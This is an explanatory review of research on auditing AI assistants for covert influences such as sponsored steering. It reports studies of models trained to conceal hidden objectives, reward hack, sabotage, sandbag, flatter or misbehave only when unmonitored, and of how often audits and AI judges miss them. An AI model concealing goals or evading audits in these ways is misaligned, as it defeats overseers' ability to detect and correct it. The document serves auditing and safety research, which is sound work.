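The method works best on planted facts. *DATE-LM* (2025) put false statements into the training data, for instance by replacing Italy with Canada, then removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each subject and retrained the model. The retrained model repeated the false facts less often, and the attribution methods reduced the rate more than simpler baselines did.

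Facts that a model picks up from ordinary text are harder to trace. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a test on 50 facts. Removing every document that annotators had marked as stating one of these facts lowered the model's accuracy by only 9 percentage points. A keyword search found 76% of the marked documents, along with others, and removing everything it found lowered accuracy by 15 points. Removing the documents chosen by influence functions and two related methods lowered accuracy even more.

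Most of the documents that mattered therefore did not state the facts. The model appears to have learned the general pattern of an answer from some of them, such as how to name a country's capital. An auditor may therefore not be able to explain a brand recommendation by finding the pages that praise the brand, because deleting them all might leave most of the preference in place. The effects are also noisy. A model retrained on all the data with a different random seed got only about 86% of the facts right, even though the researchers had selected those facts using the first model.

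Sindlinger and colleagues first established where small models had learned a particular grammatical pattern or fact by training them with and without the sentences that contained it. They then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences highly. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

General habits have proved harder to remove than facts. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to rank the examples that taught four models to admit when a question has no answer. Deleting a selected 2.5% of the data, or doubling its weight, had weak effects that sometimes went in the wrong direction. In another test, on refusing harmful requests, deleting the examples that supposedly supported refusal lowered one model's safety score from 0.841 to 0.825, while deleting random examples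 lowered it to 0.806.

Although deleting those examples did little, the influence functions had still identified places where new content would change the model a great deal. When Luo and colleagues kept the questions in those examples but rewrote the responses to discourage refusal, the safety score fell to 0.416, compared with 0.631 when they rewrote random examples the same way.

In July 2026, Rosser and Lee reported a similar result in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They studied seven habits of an OLMo model, including using bold formatting, leaning liberal and telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored 25,000 training examples by several methods, removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model. Except for refusals, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained "valid" together with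 a word like "feelings", yet removing the top-ranked 10% didn't make the model tell users less often that their feelings are valid.

Their methods did work when the source was concentrated. In a separate test, half of the training data was risky financial advice, which led the model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions 18.7% of the time. Removing 6,000 of the 12,000 examples at random lowered the rate to 13.9%, and removing the 6,000 that influence functions ranked highest lowered it to 12.2%. When another language model read the examples and chose which to remove, the rate fell to zero. This method took less computation and worked much better, probably because the bad advice was easy to recognize.

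Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the habits were already present before this final stage of training, as part of a general assistant character that almost any training on chat brings out. Training on coding problems alone produced many of them. However, the experiment was a cut-down version of real training, with about 1% of the usual data. One reader commented on their post that, in a quick replication, removing bold formatting from the right part of the data did reduce the model's use of bold. The result is best read as a warning about broad habits in this kind of model, since it doesn't prove that filtering never works.

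An assistant's preference for one mattress brand may be traceable or not, depending on how it arose. If an operator added a few hundred sponsored examples late in training, attribution would have a fair chance of finding them. A preference that built up from years of scattered reviews is more like a general habit, and there may be no small set of examples responsible for it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

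An auditor who carefully reads all the training data can still miss a harmful source. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed this in 2025 with an effect they called subliminal learning. *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything other than numbers and separators, then train a "student" model on the remaining lists. The instruction about cats is not in the student's training data. When the researchers ask for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

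In the original experiments, this effect appeared when the teacher and student started from the same underlying model. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) recounts that it largely failed between different families of models. This suggests that the effect depends on the shared starting model, not on a code for "cat" in the numbers that any model could learn. The teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it chooses, and a student built the same way picks up the preference while learning to imitate those choices. In experiments that Nief and colleagues cite, the effect disappeared when researchers excluded from training the points where models with and without the trait would have predicted different numbers.

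Reading the data, searching it for keywords and matching it against the answer would all miss such a source, because the training data never mentions cats. An auditor would also need to know which teacher model generated the data, what instructions it had and whether the student model shares its origins. With access to both models, the auditor could test the teacher for the same preference for cats. This problem matters in practice because developers often train new models on text written by older ones.

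The effect may be fragile. Nief and colleagues studied it with LoRA, a common technique that leaves a model's weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The transfer was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One student named wolves 50% of the time with the system prompt used in training and 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. An auditor who tested that student without the system prompt would have missed most of the influence.

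The evidence doesn't fully support the title's claim that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's API. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service adjusts the weights, so Nief and colleagues studied only open models.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* describes later experiments in which traits passed between model families and survived both filtering and paraphrasing of the data. An auditor therefore can't rule out a transfer just because the two models come from different companies.

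The student's trait may also differ from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's favourite colour also made students favour similar colours, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's favourite. Testing a student only for the teacher's exact preference could therefore miss part of the influence.

*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method for identifying a transferred trait without knowing in advance what it is. The researchers tested it on one small model, using a teacher given the same instruction in every task. The method assumes that the teacher expresses the trait consistently across tasks, which would not be true of a preference that appears only when someone asks about mattresses.

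## Searching for an influence nobody has named

In the tests described so far, the tester either suspected a source, such as an advertisement, a memory or a web page, or had noticed a symptom, such as an assistant recommending brand B unusually often. A regulator who wants to know whether an assistant steers its users at all may have neither. With no suspected source to remove, the regulator can't run a paired test, and with no symptom, they don't know which outcome to count. They can then only look through a large number of answers for anything that resembles steering.

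### Judging one answer at a time

No one can read millions of conversations, so auditors increasingly use AI models to judge them. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) measures how well these judges detect covert steering, which it divides into ten categories: strategic vagueness, unjustified claims of authority, needless refusals, invented consensus, unsafe computer code, commercial promotion, political slant, flattering agreement with the user, emotional pressure and disinformation.

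The researchers set up two small open models to steer their answers only on chosen subjects, so that they would know which answers were steered. In one setting the assistant promoted Mercedes whenever a question was about cars, and in another it refused to discuss pizza. Each category had 400 prompts, 4,000 in all, and about half of them triggered the steering.

The judges saw each question with its answer. Some were told which category to look for, and others only to look for manipulation in general. Three models also did the task with the definitions of all ten categories provided.

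| Judge | What it was told | Steered answers missed | Clean answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | The right category | 12% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | All ten categories | 9% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | No category | 20% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | The right category | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | All ten categories | 18% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | No category | 27% | 10% |
| o3 | The right category | 22% | 10% |
| o3 | All ten categories | 33% | 13% |
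| o3 | No category | 52% | 3% |

Giving a judge all ten definitions made it miss fewer steered answers but flag more clean ones. An auditor who instead ran ten specialised judges would get the false alarms of all ten.

Miss rates varied widely between categories, which the averages don't show. When told nothing about what to look for, o3 missed every strategically vague answer and GPT-4.1 missed 96% of them, probably because an evasive answer looks like ordinary caution. But for commercial promotion, the category closest to the mattress question, GPT-4.1 missed 32% of answers when told to look for commercial manipulation and only 3.5% when told nothing, although its false alarms rose from 13% to 32%. GPT-5.4 and o3 also missed fewer of these answers when told nothing. This may be because the definition makes a judge look for signs of sponsorship, and an answer that simply recommends a Mercedes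 contains none.

Some of the judges' apparent errors may be errors in the labels. Three people checked 40 answers in each category. Their majority verdict always matched the intended label in three categories, but only 87.5% of the time for needless refusals and unsafe code. A judge might also have flagged an answer for a real problem that belonged to a different category.

### When steering is rare

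Half the answers in this experiment were steered, but the share in a commercial assistant is probably much smaller. That makes a great difference to precision, the share of flagged answers that really are steered:

precision = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

TPR is the share of steered answers that the judge flags, FPR is the share of clean answers that it flags, and p is the prevalence of steering.

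Suppose an auditor collects 100,000 answers, of which 1,000 are steered, and asks GPT-4.1 to flag the steered ones without naming a category. It catches 800 of the 1,000, but it also flags 19% of the 99,000 clean answers, or 18,810 false alarms. Precision is 800/19,610, or about 4%, compared with about 81% when half the answers are steered. A person who spent two minutes on each flagged answer would need about 650 hours and would still miss the other 200 steered answers. If only 100 answers were steered, precision would be about 0.4%.

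For at least half the flags to be correct, the judge's false-alarm rate must be no higher than TPR × p/(1 − p), where TPR is the share of steered answers the judge catches and p is the share of all answers that are steered. If 1% of answers are steered and the judge catches 80% of them, the limit is about 0.8%. The lowest average false-alarm rate in the study was 3%, for o3.

The judge that scores best on a balanced test may therefore be a poor choice in practice. With no category to look for, o3 had the lowest F1 of the three, a score that combines precision with the share of steered answers caught. But among the same 100,000 answers, it would catch 480 steered ones and raise only 2,970 false alarms, a precision of about 14%. An auditor with few staff who only needs to find some examples might prefer o3.

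Srivastav and colleagues conclude that using more capable models as judges doesn't solve the detection problem, and that bans on manipulative AI, such as the EU's, will be hard to enforce until detection improves. Their evidence on capability is weaker than the rest of their evidence. GPT-5.4 missed more steered answers than GPT-4.1, but its flags would be more precise. If 1% of answers were steered, about 7% of the answers GPT-5.4 flagged would actually be steered, compared with 4% for GPT-4.1. They also tested no judge newer than GPT-5.4, and ChatGPT now runs on GPT-6 models.

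### Patterns across many answers

A fair objection is that this steering was artificial, since small models produced it on instruction and each test was a single question and answer. Srivastav and colleagues reply that these conditions made the judges' task easier, because the steering was overt and real steering could be subtler or spread over a long conversation. This is a good reply if the judge reads answers one at a time. An auditor who pools many answers may do better, because a pattern can be obvious even when each answer looks innocent. For example, an auditor would easily notice an assistant recommending a Mercedes in reply to 200 different questions about cars, even though any one of those recommendations would be unremarkable.

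Even an unreliable judge can help to find such a pattern. The share of answers it flags is

flag rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

With GPT-4.1's figures, 19% of answers would be flagged if none were steered, and 19.61% if 1% were. An auditor might compare 100,000 answers from an old version of an assistant that doesn't steer with 100,000 from a new version that steers 1% of its answers. The difference between the two flag rates would typically vary by about 0.18 percentage points by chance, so a gap of 0.61 points would be fairly strong evidence that something had changed, even if the auditor couldn't tell which answers were steered.

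The comparison works only if the judge raises false alarms at the same rate in both sets. GPT-4.1's false-alarm rate ranged from about 1% to 34% across the ten categories, so a slight change in what users asked could easily produce a gap of 0.61 points. The auditor should therefore ask both versions the same questions.

Pooling works much better when the steering is concentrated in one subject. Suppose all 1,000 steered answers are among 2,000 answers about mattresses. The judge would flag 800 steered and 190 clean answers in that group, or 49.5%, compared with 19% everywhere else. About 81% of the group's flags would be correct, because sorting the answers by subject has raised the prevalence from 1% to 50%, even though the judge is no more accurate than before. The auditor doesn't need to suspect mattresses in advance, but trying thousands of groupings requires a stricter threshold to rule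 out chance differences.

Pooling answers from different users would hide some steering. If an assistant told both liberals and conservatives that they were right, its answers might show no political slant on average. The auditor would have to group the answers by the user's opinion as well as by subject.

OpenAI has tried a form of pooling on real conversations from users whose settings allow it. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes AI judges that look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse, consider whether ChatGPT caused it, and then group the problems they find. The judges had no list of faults to look for, but they still found known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone. In one conversation, ChatGPT ended eight consecutive messages with the same offer to continue, which would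 have been harmless if made only once.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. But worsening mood is a poor signal of covert steering, because most people in the sponsored-book experiment didn't notice the steering, and a user who is happy with a sponsored mattress shows no drop in mood for the judge to detect. Sheahan also found that newer judges detected problems better, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o3 ahead of o1. The comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 doesn't fit this pattern well, but the two studies used different models and looked for different faults. OpenAI's test set, like the one in *Unknown Unknowns*, contained more problems than normal use would.

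There is also evidence that released models have unexpected habits that nobody planted. In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find more than 1,300 behaviour patterns in six models with publicly available weights. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian. When the researchers repeated the prompts many times, some of the behaviours appeared in only 1% of responses, so an auditor who tried such a prompt once would nearly always miss the behaviour. Most of these habits are faults rather than steering. Because the researchers were looking for prompts that produce odd behaviour, the catalogue doesn't show how often ordinary users encounter it.

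### Auditing games

An auditor can question a model directly as well as read its past answers. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to discover it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an influential auditing game in which they trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and to conceal it when asked about it. The objective was reward hacking, which means doing whatever earns a high score in training even if it defeats the purpose of the score. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model with different tools and degrees of access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that direct questioning never revealed the objective under realistic conditions. Tools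 that break a model's internal activations into recognisable features could recover it.

The game showed that people can find a concealed objective, but four teams are too few to estimate how often they will. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 19% to 99%. The same people can't play again with the same model once they know the answer. The result also doesn't extend to every kind of concealment. In a later game that Sheshadri and colleagues mention, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

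AuditBench makes the game repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI investigator. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, encouraging emotional attachment or expressing doubts about AI regulation. The models had extra training not to confess. The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and usually had one additional tool. It then made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. There were 16 runs for each model with each tool.

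| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers that the model completes from a given opening | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts and summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
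| Chat, plus changes to the model's activations meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools used a second model to write varied inputs. The same techniques did no better than ordinary chat when the investigator had to write its own inputs.

Making a model write the user's messages can reveal behaviour that asking questions does not. In one example, some models gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An investigator using ordinary chat rarely discovered this, because it had no reason to claim to work there. When the model wrote the user's messages, it wrote as people who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, both with weaker training against confessing. This technique might be useful for assistants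 that treat some users differently, but ChatGPT's ordinary chat page offers no way to use it.

White-box tools helped with some models, but the best black-box tools did better overall. Much of the difficulty was in using the evidence, so this result doesn't show that access to a model's internals has little value. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and Petri's summaries described this directly, but investigators mistook it for a tendency to agree with the user. In some runs, the investigator could ask the model to continue a raw text but had to write that text itself. It never tried this in two thirds of those runs. A more capable investigator might make better use of all these tools.

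How a model learned its behaviour also mattered a great deal. The hardest models to audit had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Audits of these models succeeded 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even these models may be easier to audit than one whose behaviour developed gradually throughout training.

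AuditBench also can't measure how often an investigator falsely accuses a clean model, because every model in it has something to find. An investigator that always guessed "flattery" would sometimes be right and would never be penalized for a false alarm. The base-rate calculation depends on that false-alarm rate.

Anthropic did include clean models in a smaller exercise. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, report that a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two clean ones. The saboteurs were not trained to conceal what they did, which makes them much easier to find than a covert influence. With only two clean models, an auditor who wrongly flagged clean models half the time would also have a 25% chance of clearing both.

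### What the auditor knows beforehand

Results from automated audits also depend on the information the auditing program has about the behaviour. For *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri, in which one model invents a situation and plays it out with the model under test, while other models score the result from 1 to 10. The researchers looked for harmful compliance, sycophancy and reward hacking in coding tasks, and changed only the background material that the auditing model received.

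With one pair of models, the average score for reward hacking rose from 1.7 to 6.1 when the auditing model could read records of the tested model's behaviour on a related benchmark. Most of the increase across the experiment seems to have come from a description of the benchmark, because its abstract alone had nearly the same effect. With another pair, giving the auditing model a real codebase to make the situations more realistic lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3. The researchers found no consistent effect on harmful compliance or sycophancy.

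The models under test were the same throughout, so a low score may mean only that the auditing program didn't generate the right situation. Anyone comparing two assistants should give the program the same material for both. Even then, the audit could miss an assistant's faults if they fall outside the situations the program tends to generate.

The most serious failures involve influences that serve one particular party. Lamerton and Roger found that black-box audits did not detect models trained with a narrow loyalty unless the auditor knew whom the loyalty served, and even then the audits rarely succeeded.

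Another approach reduces what the auditor has to know. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, look for a behaviour by briefly training the model to show it. If the behaviour is already present but appears only in rare situations, a little training should bring it out everywhere. A model without the behaviour has to learn it from the beginning. The auditor therefore lets the training change only a small random share of the adjustable weights, and measures

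recovered share = behaviour score after limited training / behaviour score after full training.

The useful share of adjustable weights lies between the level at which no model learns anything and the level at which every model learns the behaviour. Kane and colleagues tried this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run computer code when it has not. After training that could change 5% of the weights in a small add-on, the recovered share was 64% for these false claims. It was zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier search had failed to find in the model.

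The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour. In one experiment, five models misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. Ten prompting techniques could not distinguish these models from clean ones, but limited training could. The training examples don't have to match the behaviour exactly. For an AuditBench model that doubted AI regulation, the examples argued for releasing powerful AI quickly. The method distinguished the original model from all seven AuditBench models tested, but the researchers had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly.

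An auditor who suspected covert promotion but did not know which products were involved could, in principle, train the assistant's model on general examples of covert promotion and see how readily it learned them. The auditor would need access to the weights or a suitable training service, and another model or behaviour for comparison. It is unclear how close the examples must be to the real behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a behaviour or reports one that isn't there. A positive result would not identify the trigger, so the auditor could not tell a mattress buyer whether the promotion had affected their answer.

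## What outside access can and cannot show

Most auditors don't have the access needed to train a model to test for hidden behaviour. They can send questions through an API or type them into the public chat page. Researchers often choose the API because it is cheaper and gives them more control, and then draw conclusions about the assistant that the public uses. Those conclusions are reliable only if the model behaves similarly through the API and on the chat page.

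### The API and the chat page

Wang and colleagues compared the API with the chat page between March and May 2026 for two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. They used nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on subjects such as arithmetic, common sense, social bias and flattery. Their software opened a new chat for each question, with memory and, where possible, web search switched off. It waited until every session was ready, so that the same question reached the API and the chat page within seconds of each other, and ran each test five times.

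The API's average advantage was 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6), but individual results varied much more. In the flattery test, the model reads two versions of a personal dispute, one in which the person asking is in the right and one with the roles reversed. It fails if it sides with the person asking both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed on 73% of these pairs through the API and only 44% on the chat page. Across the seven systems, the pass rate was about 12 points lower on the chat page, although GPT-5.3 Instant did slightly better there. An auditor who measured flattery through the API would usually have underestimated how much chat page users get.

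Even the ranking of models can change between the API and the chat page. On the social-bias test, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the chat page (90.8% to 93.9%).

Adding leaked system prompts to the API hardly changed the average gap, but it had large effects in the flattery test and didn't always bring the results closer to the chat page's. GPT-5.4's pass rate fell from 85% to 73%, close to the chat page's 76%. Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 79% to 88%, further from the chat page's 68%. System prompts evidently influence these answers a lot, but the leaked texts may be old or incomplete, and a tester can't rely on them to replicate the chat product.

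Wang and colleagues could not confirm that each API and chat page ran exactly the same model, so part of the gap may come from a difference between models. This makes the gap harder to explain, but a different model on the chat page would be one more reason to test the chat page itself rather than the API.

Benchmark questions are also unlike most conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) tested longer exchanges with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5. Another model, Kimi K2, played a user who believed in a conspiracy, showed signs of mania or psychosis, or was developing a pseudo-scientific theory. Each of 14 opening messages began a 20-turn conversation with each ChatGPT model through each route, for a total of 56 conversations. Research assistants copied every message to and from the chat page by hand. Two people graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such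 as treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside support.

ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the chat page, where it suggested outside support 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 differed less, and behaved somewhat worse on the chat page. A researcher using only the API would therefore have overestimated the improvement from one model to the next, even though OpenAI's documentation presents these two API models as the way to evaluate what people get on the chat page.

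The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only 14 conversations and the graders agreed only moderately. The factor of 40 probably depends on very few suggestions through the API. OpenAI has also replaced both models. But together with the benchmark results, the study suggests that the API's error has no fixed direction or size, so an auditor can't measure an influence through the API and then adjust the result for that error.

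### Repeating questions in the product itself

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues audited shopping advice by putting their questions to the APIs of ChatGPT and Gemini as well as to the three public services. With three repeats, they made 1,755 requests and received 1,536 answers. Nearly all the missing answers came from searches in which they could not recover an AI Overview.

Some features of the answers were stable enough to show up in a small sample. When ChatGPT's chat page named a product, the answer stated a preference in the first person ("my pick") 79% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. Other features varied when the same question was repeated. Across three repeats, the answers differed on whether to call any product the "best" for 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the service, and the products themselves changed even more. A screenshot of ChatGPT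 endorsing a phone is therefore fair evidence of how its answers describe phones, but it doesn't reliably show which phone it usually recommends.

Three repeats are enough to establish that answers vary, but too few to find out what they contain. If a brand appears in a share p of the answers to a question, then

chance of seeing it at least once in n answers = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A brand that appears in 10% of answers has a 27% chance of appearing at least once in three answers, and it takes 29 answers to raise that chance to 95%. Small samples also miss websites that ChatGPT cites. The average number of different sites per question rose from 2.65 after one request to 5.56 after three, and further requests would probably have turned up more.

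Repeating questions also provides a baseline for comparing the API with the chat page. When the researchers repeated a question a couple of hours later, the chat page's citations overlapped by only 26% with its own earlier ones, and the API's by 38% with its own. The 12% overlap between the sites that ChatGPT cited through the two routes should be compared with those figures, not with 100%. The routes still differ, and changing search results are an unlikely explanation because each API request followed the chat answer by a fraction of a second.

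ChatGPT also cited manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus more often through the API, and technology publishers such as TechRadar more often on the chat page. Someone investigating whether ChatGPT relies on sellers' own claims could have reached different conclusions depending on whether they tested the API or the chat page. The researchers can't say what caused the difference, since the models and their settings may not have matched.

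When a product offers no API, auditors can enter questions into the real product by hand, which is slow, or build a copy of the assistant, which is faster to test but may give different results. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), which examined Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, describes this tradeoff. A copy will also lack features that exist only in the product. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) points to a growing number of ChatGPT health features that researchers can't reproduce through the API.

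Software can send questions through a chatbot's web page automatically, but the service's terms may forbid it. Wang and colleagues limited their software to 150 questions every three hours, partly to avoid burdening the services. Detecting a rise from 30% to 32% in how often ChatGPT recommends an advertiser's mattress takes about 16,800 answers. Collecting them at Wang and colleagues' rate would take two weeks, running day and night, and OpenAI might change the product before the test finished.

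### What a tester can vary, see or only guess

The table adapts the layers that Wang and colleagues distinguish to the position of someone testing ChatGPT from outside, and adds advertising.

| Layer | Can vary | Can see | Can only guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and conversation | All of it | All of it | Whether software alters it before the model reads it |
| Routing and experiments | Account, plan and network | A model label, where there is one | The version or test group that an account gets |
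| Memory | Notes in the tester's own account | A memory page and an incomplete list of sources | The text actually inserted, and what other accounts contain |
| System prompt | A leaked copy, through the API | Leaked text of uncertain age | The current text |
| Web search | Whether it runs, and any page the tester publishes | Cited pages, and all returned pages in the API | How search ranks pages, and uncited pages in the chat product |
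| Sampling and reasoning settings | Mostly through the API | The API's settings | The chat page's settings |
| Model | The choice among models on offer | Changes in behaviour | The exact version and its training data |
| Serving machinery | Nothing | Nothing directly | Hardware, batching and caching |
| Final processing | Nothing | The finished answer | Anything that software removed or rewrote |
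| Advertising | A campaign, with an advertiser's help | Labelled advertisements | Any effect of payments on training or ranking |

Several of these layers can change without notice. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) use the title term for an undisclosed change that materially affects how a system behaves towards users, such as a new model, system prompt, search component or routing rule. They scored nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on their disclosures. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model currently in use was the one the developer had evaluated.

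A model's name doesn't reliably identify the version being tested. DeepSeek has offered a model called "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the underlying model several times, and only two of the nine developers publish a central list showing which version each such name currently refers to. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results for ChatGPT-5 from October 2025 with those of an earlier project from August. Under the same name, the model had gone from about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour to roughly the reverse.

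Outsiders can catch some of these changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 API services with hourly requests for more than four months, recording the probabilities the models gave to a single next token. It identified 37 suspected changes across 29 services. All but three of the changes affected models whose weights are public, where a customer might have expected more stability. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) introduces a method that needs only the text of the answers. It looks for prompts on which the model is nearly undecided between two outputs, because even a tiny change to the model can noticeably shift its answers to those prompts.

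Both methods suit an API better than a chat page, where a new memory or search result could also set off the alarm. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes whether a provider has substituted another model from whether the same named service still has last month's configuration. An auditor usually needs to know whether the configuration is the same. If a monitor raises an alarm halfway through a test, the auditor shouldn't pool the answers from before and after it. But the alarm doesn't identify what changed or show that shopping advice changed.

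An operator may also run an A/B test, which assigns users at random to different versions and compares the results. Wang and colleagues checked for this by giving the social-bias test to three accounts with each provider, and found no significant differences in accuracy. ChatGPT's three accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%. This is weak evidence against A/B testing, because if an A/B test covered 10% of accounts, all three accounts would fall outside it 73% of the time.

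A/B tests are especially likely to mislead audits that use sock puppets. If a tester creates one account posing as a rich customer and another posing as a poor one, and OpenAI assigns them to different versions of the assistant, the tester may mistake the difference between versions for discrimination. Creating many accounts of each kind makes this less likely. If the tester suspects that a memory causes the difference, they can instead add and remove it within the same account.

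It is even harder for outsiders to examine the memories an assistant stores about other people. Finding out how many users have a note about back pain, and how often ChatGPT selects it, would require OpenAI's records. Field evaluations and data donations provide some information, but only about people who volunteer, so an outsider can often show that an influence is possible but can't estimate how common it is.

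### How much access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access can't support a rigorous audit. An auditor with a model's weights and activations can attack it more effectively, study its inner workings more thoroughly and train it further. Outside-the-box access would fill in much of the last column of the table. For example, an auditor who can read the current system prompt doesn't need to infer a sales instruction from thousands of answers.

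Others have defended black-box auditing. mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), by a blogger whose company audits algorithms this way, dismissed the paper as the work of academics writing about something that mostly happens outside academia. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and argues that its results reflect how the system would behave in practice. That is true only if the auditor tests the system people actually use, which an API audit of ChatGPT does not. Inspecting the weights has the same problem, because they contain no memories, search results or system prompt, so deeper access to one component can be less informative than shallow access to the whole product.

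Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, replaced this general argument with measurements. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors on three tasks. For each task they varied the depth of the probe's access to the model, the amount of data it had from the model, and the probe's size, which stood for computing power. If two combinations gave equally good audits, the auditor could trade one resource for another.

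In the first task, the probe estimated a classifier's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups of people. More queries reduced the probe's average error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, while access to the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined entirely by the model's outputs. An auditor checking whether an assistant recommends more expensive mattresses to people who seem rich has a similar task, and would probably learn more from another thousand answers than from the weights.

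The second task involved a dishonest developer. Given a query and a response, the probe had to decide whether the response was genuine or came from a different input. The researchers chose a substitute input that reversed the model's prediction but produced a similar level of confidence. They scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is guessing. When the probe could see only the model's yes-or-no prediction, it scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The probe needed this extra access because a plausible false output contains no trace of the substitution.

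A company that runs a chat product could recognise an auditor's account and give it cleaner answers, and the auditor could ask any number of questions without noticing. Volkswagen's diesel scandal, which Vadlamani and colleagues mention as a case of manipulated testing, is the obvious precedent. Comparing the auditor's results with answers from ordinary people's accounts might expose the deception, but only if the company had not recognised those people as part of the audit.

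For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights, and the probe had to recognise when a reply was a lie. More data could partly replace access. The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so a developer could give an auditor most of the benefit without opening the whole model. However, the trade-off between data and access depended on the model. On Mistral's model, more data could make up for the missing layers, and deeper layers continued to help.

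These probes were trained on models that a system prompt had instructed to deceive. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on other kinds of lies, the average score with full access and the most training data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on one kind the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Adding training examples often lowered the scores on these other lies slightly, perhaps because the probes were learning the signs of the system prompt's particular instruction. An auditor who doesn't know what kind of deception to expect may therefore get much less from internal access than the headline scores suggest.

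The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five input numbers and fewer than 900 weights each. Those experiments illustrate when access should matter, but their numbers don't carry over to ChatGPT. The third task is more realistic in scale, though its lies came from a benchmark and the probes needed examples already labelled as lies. The trade-off charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination, so an auditor with a single run shouldn't expect to match them.

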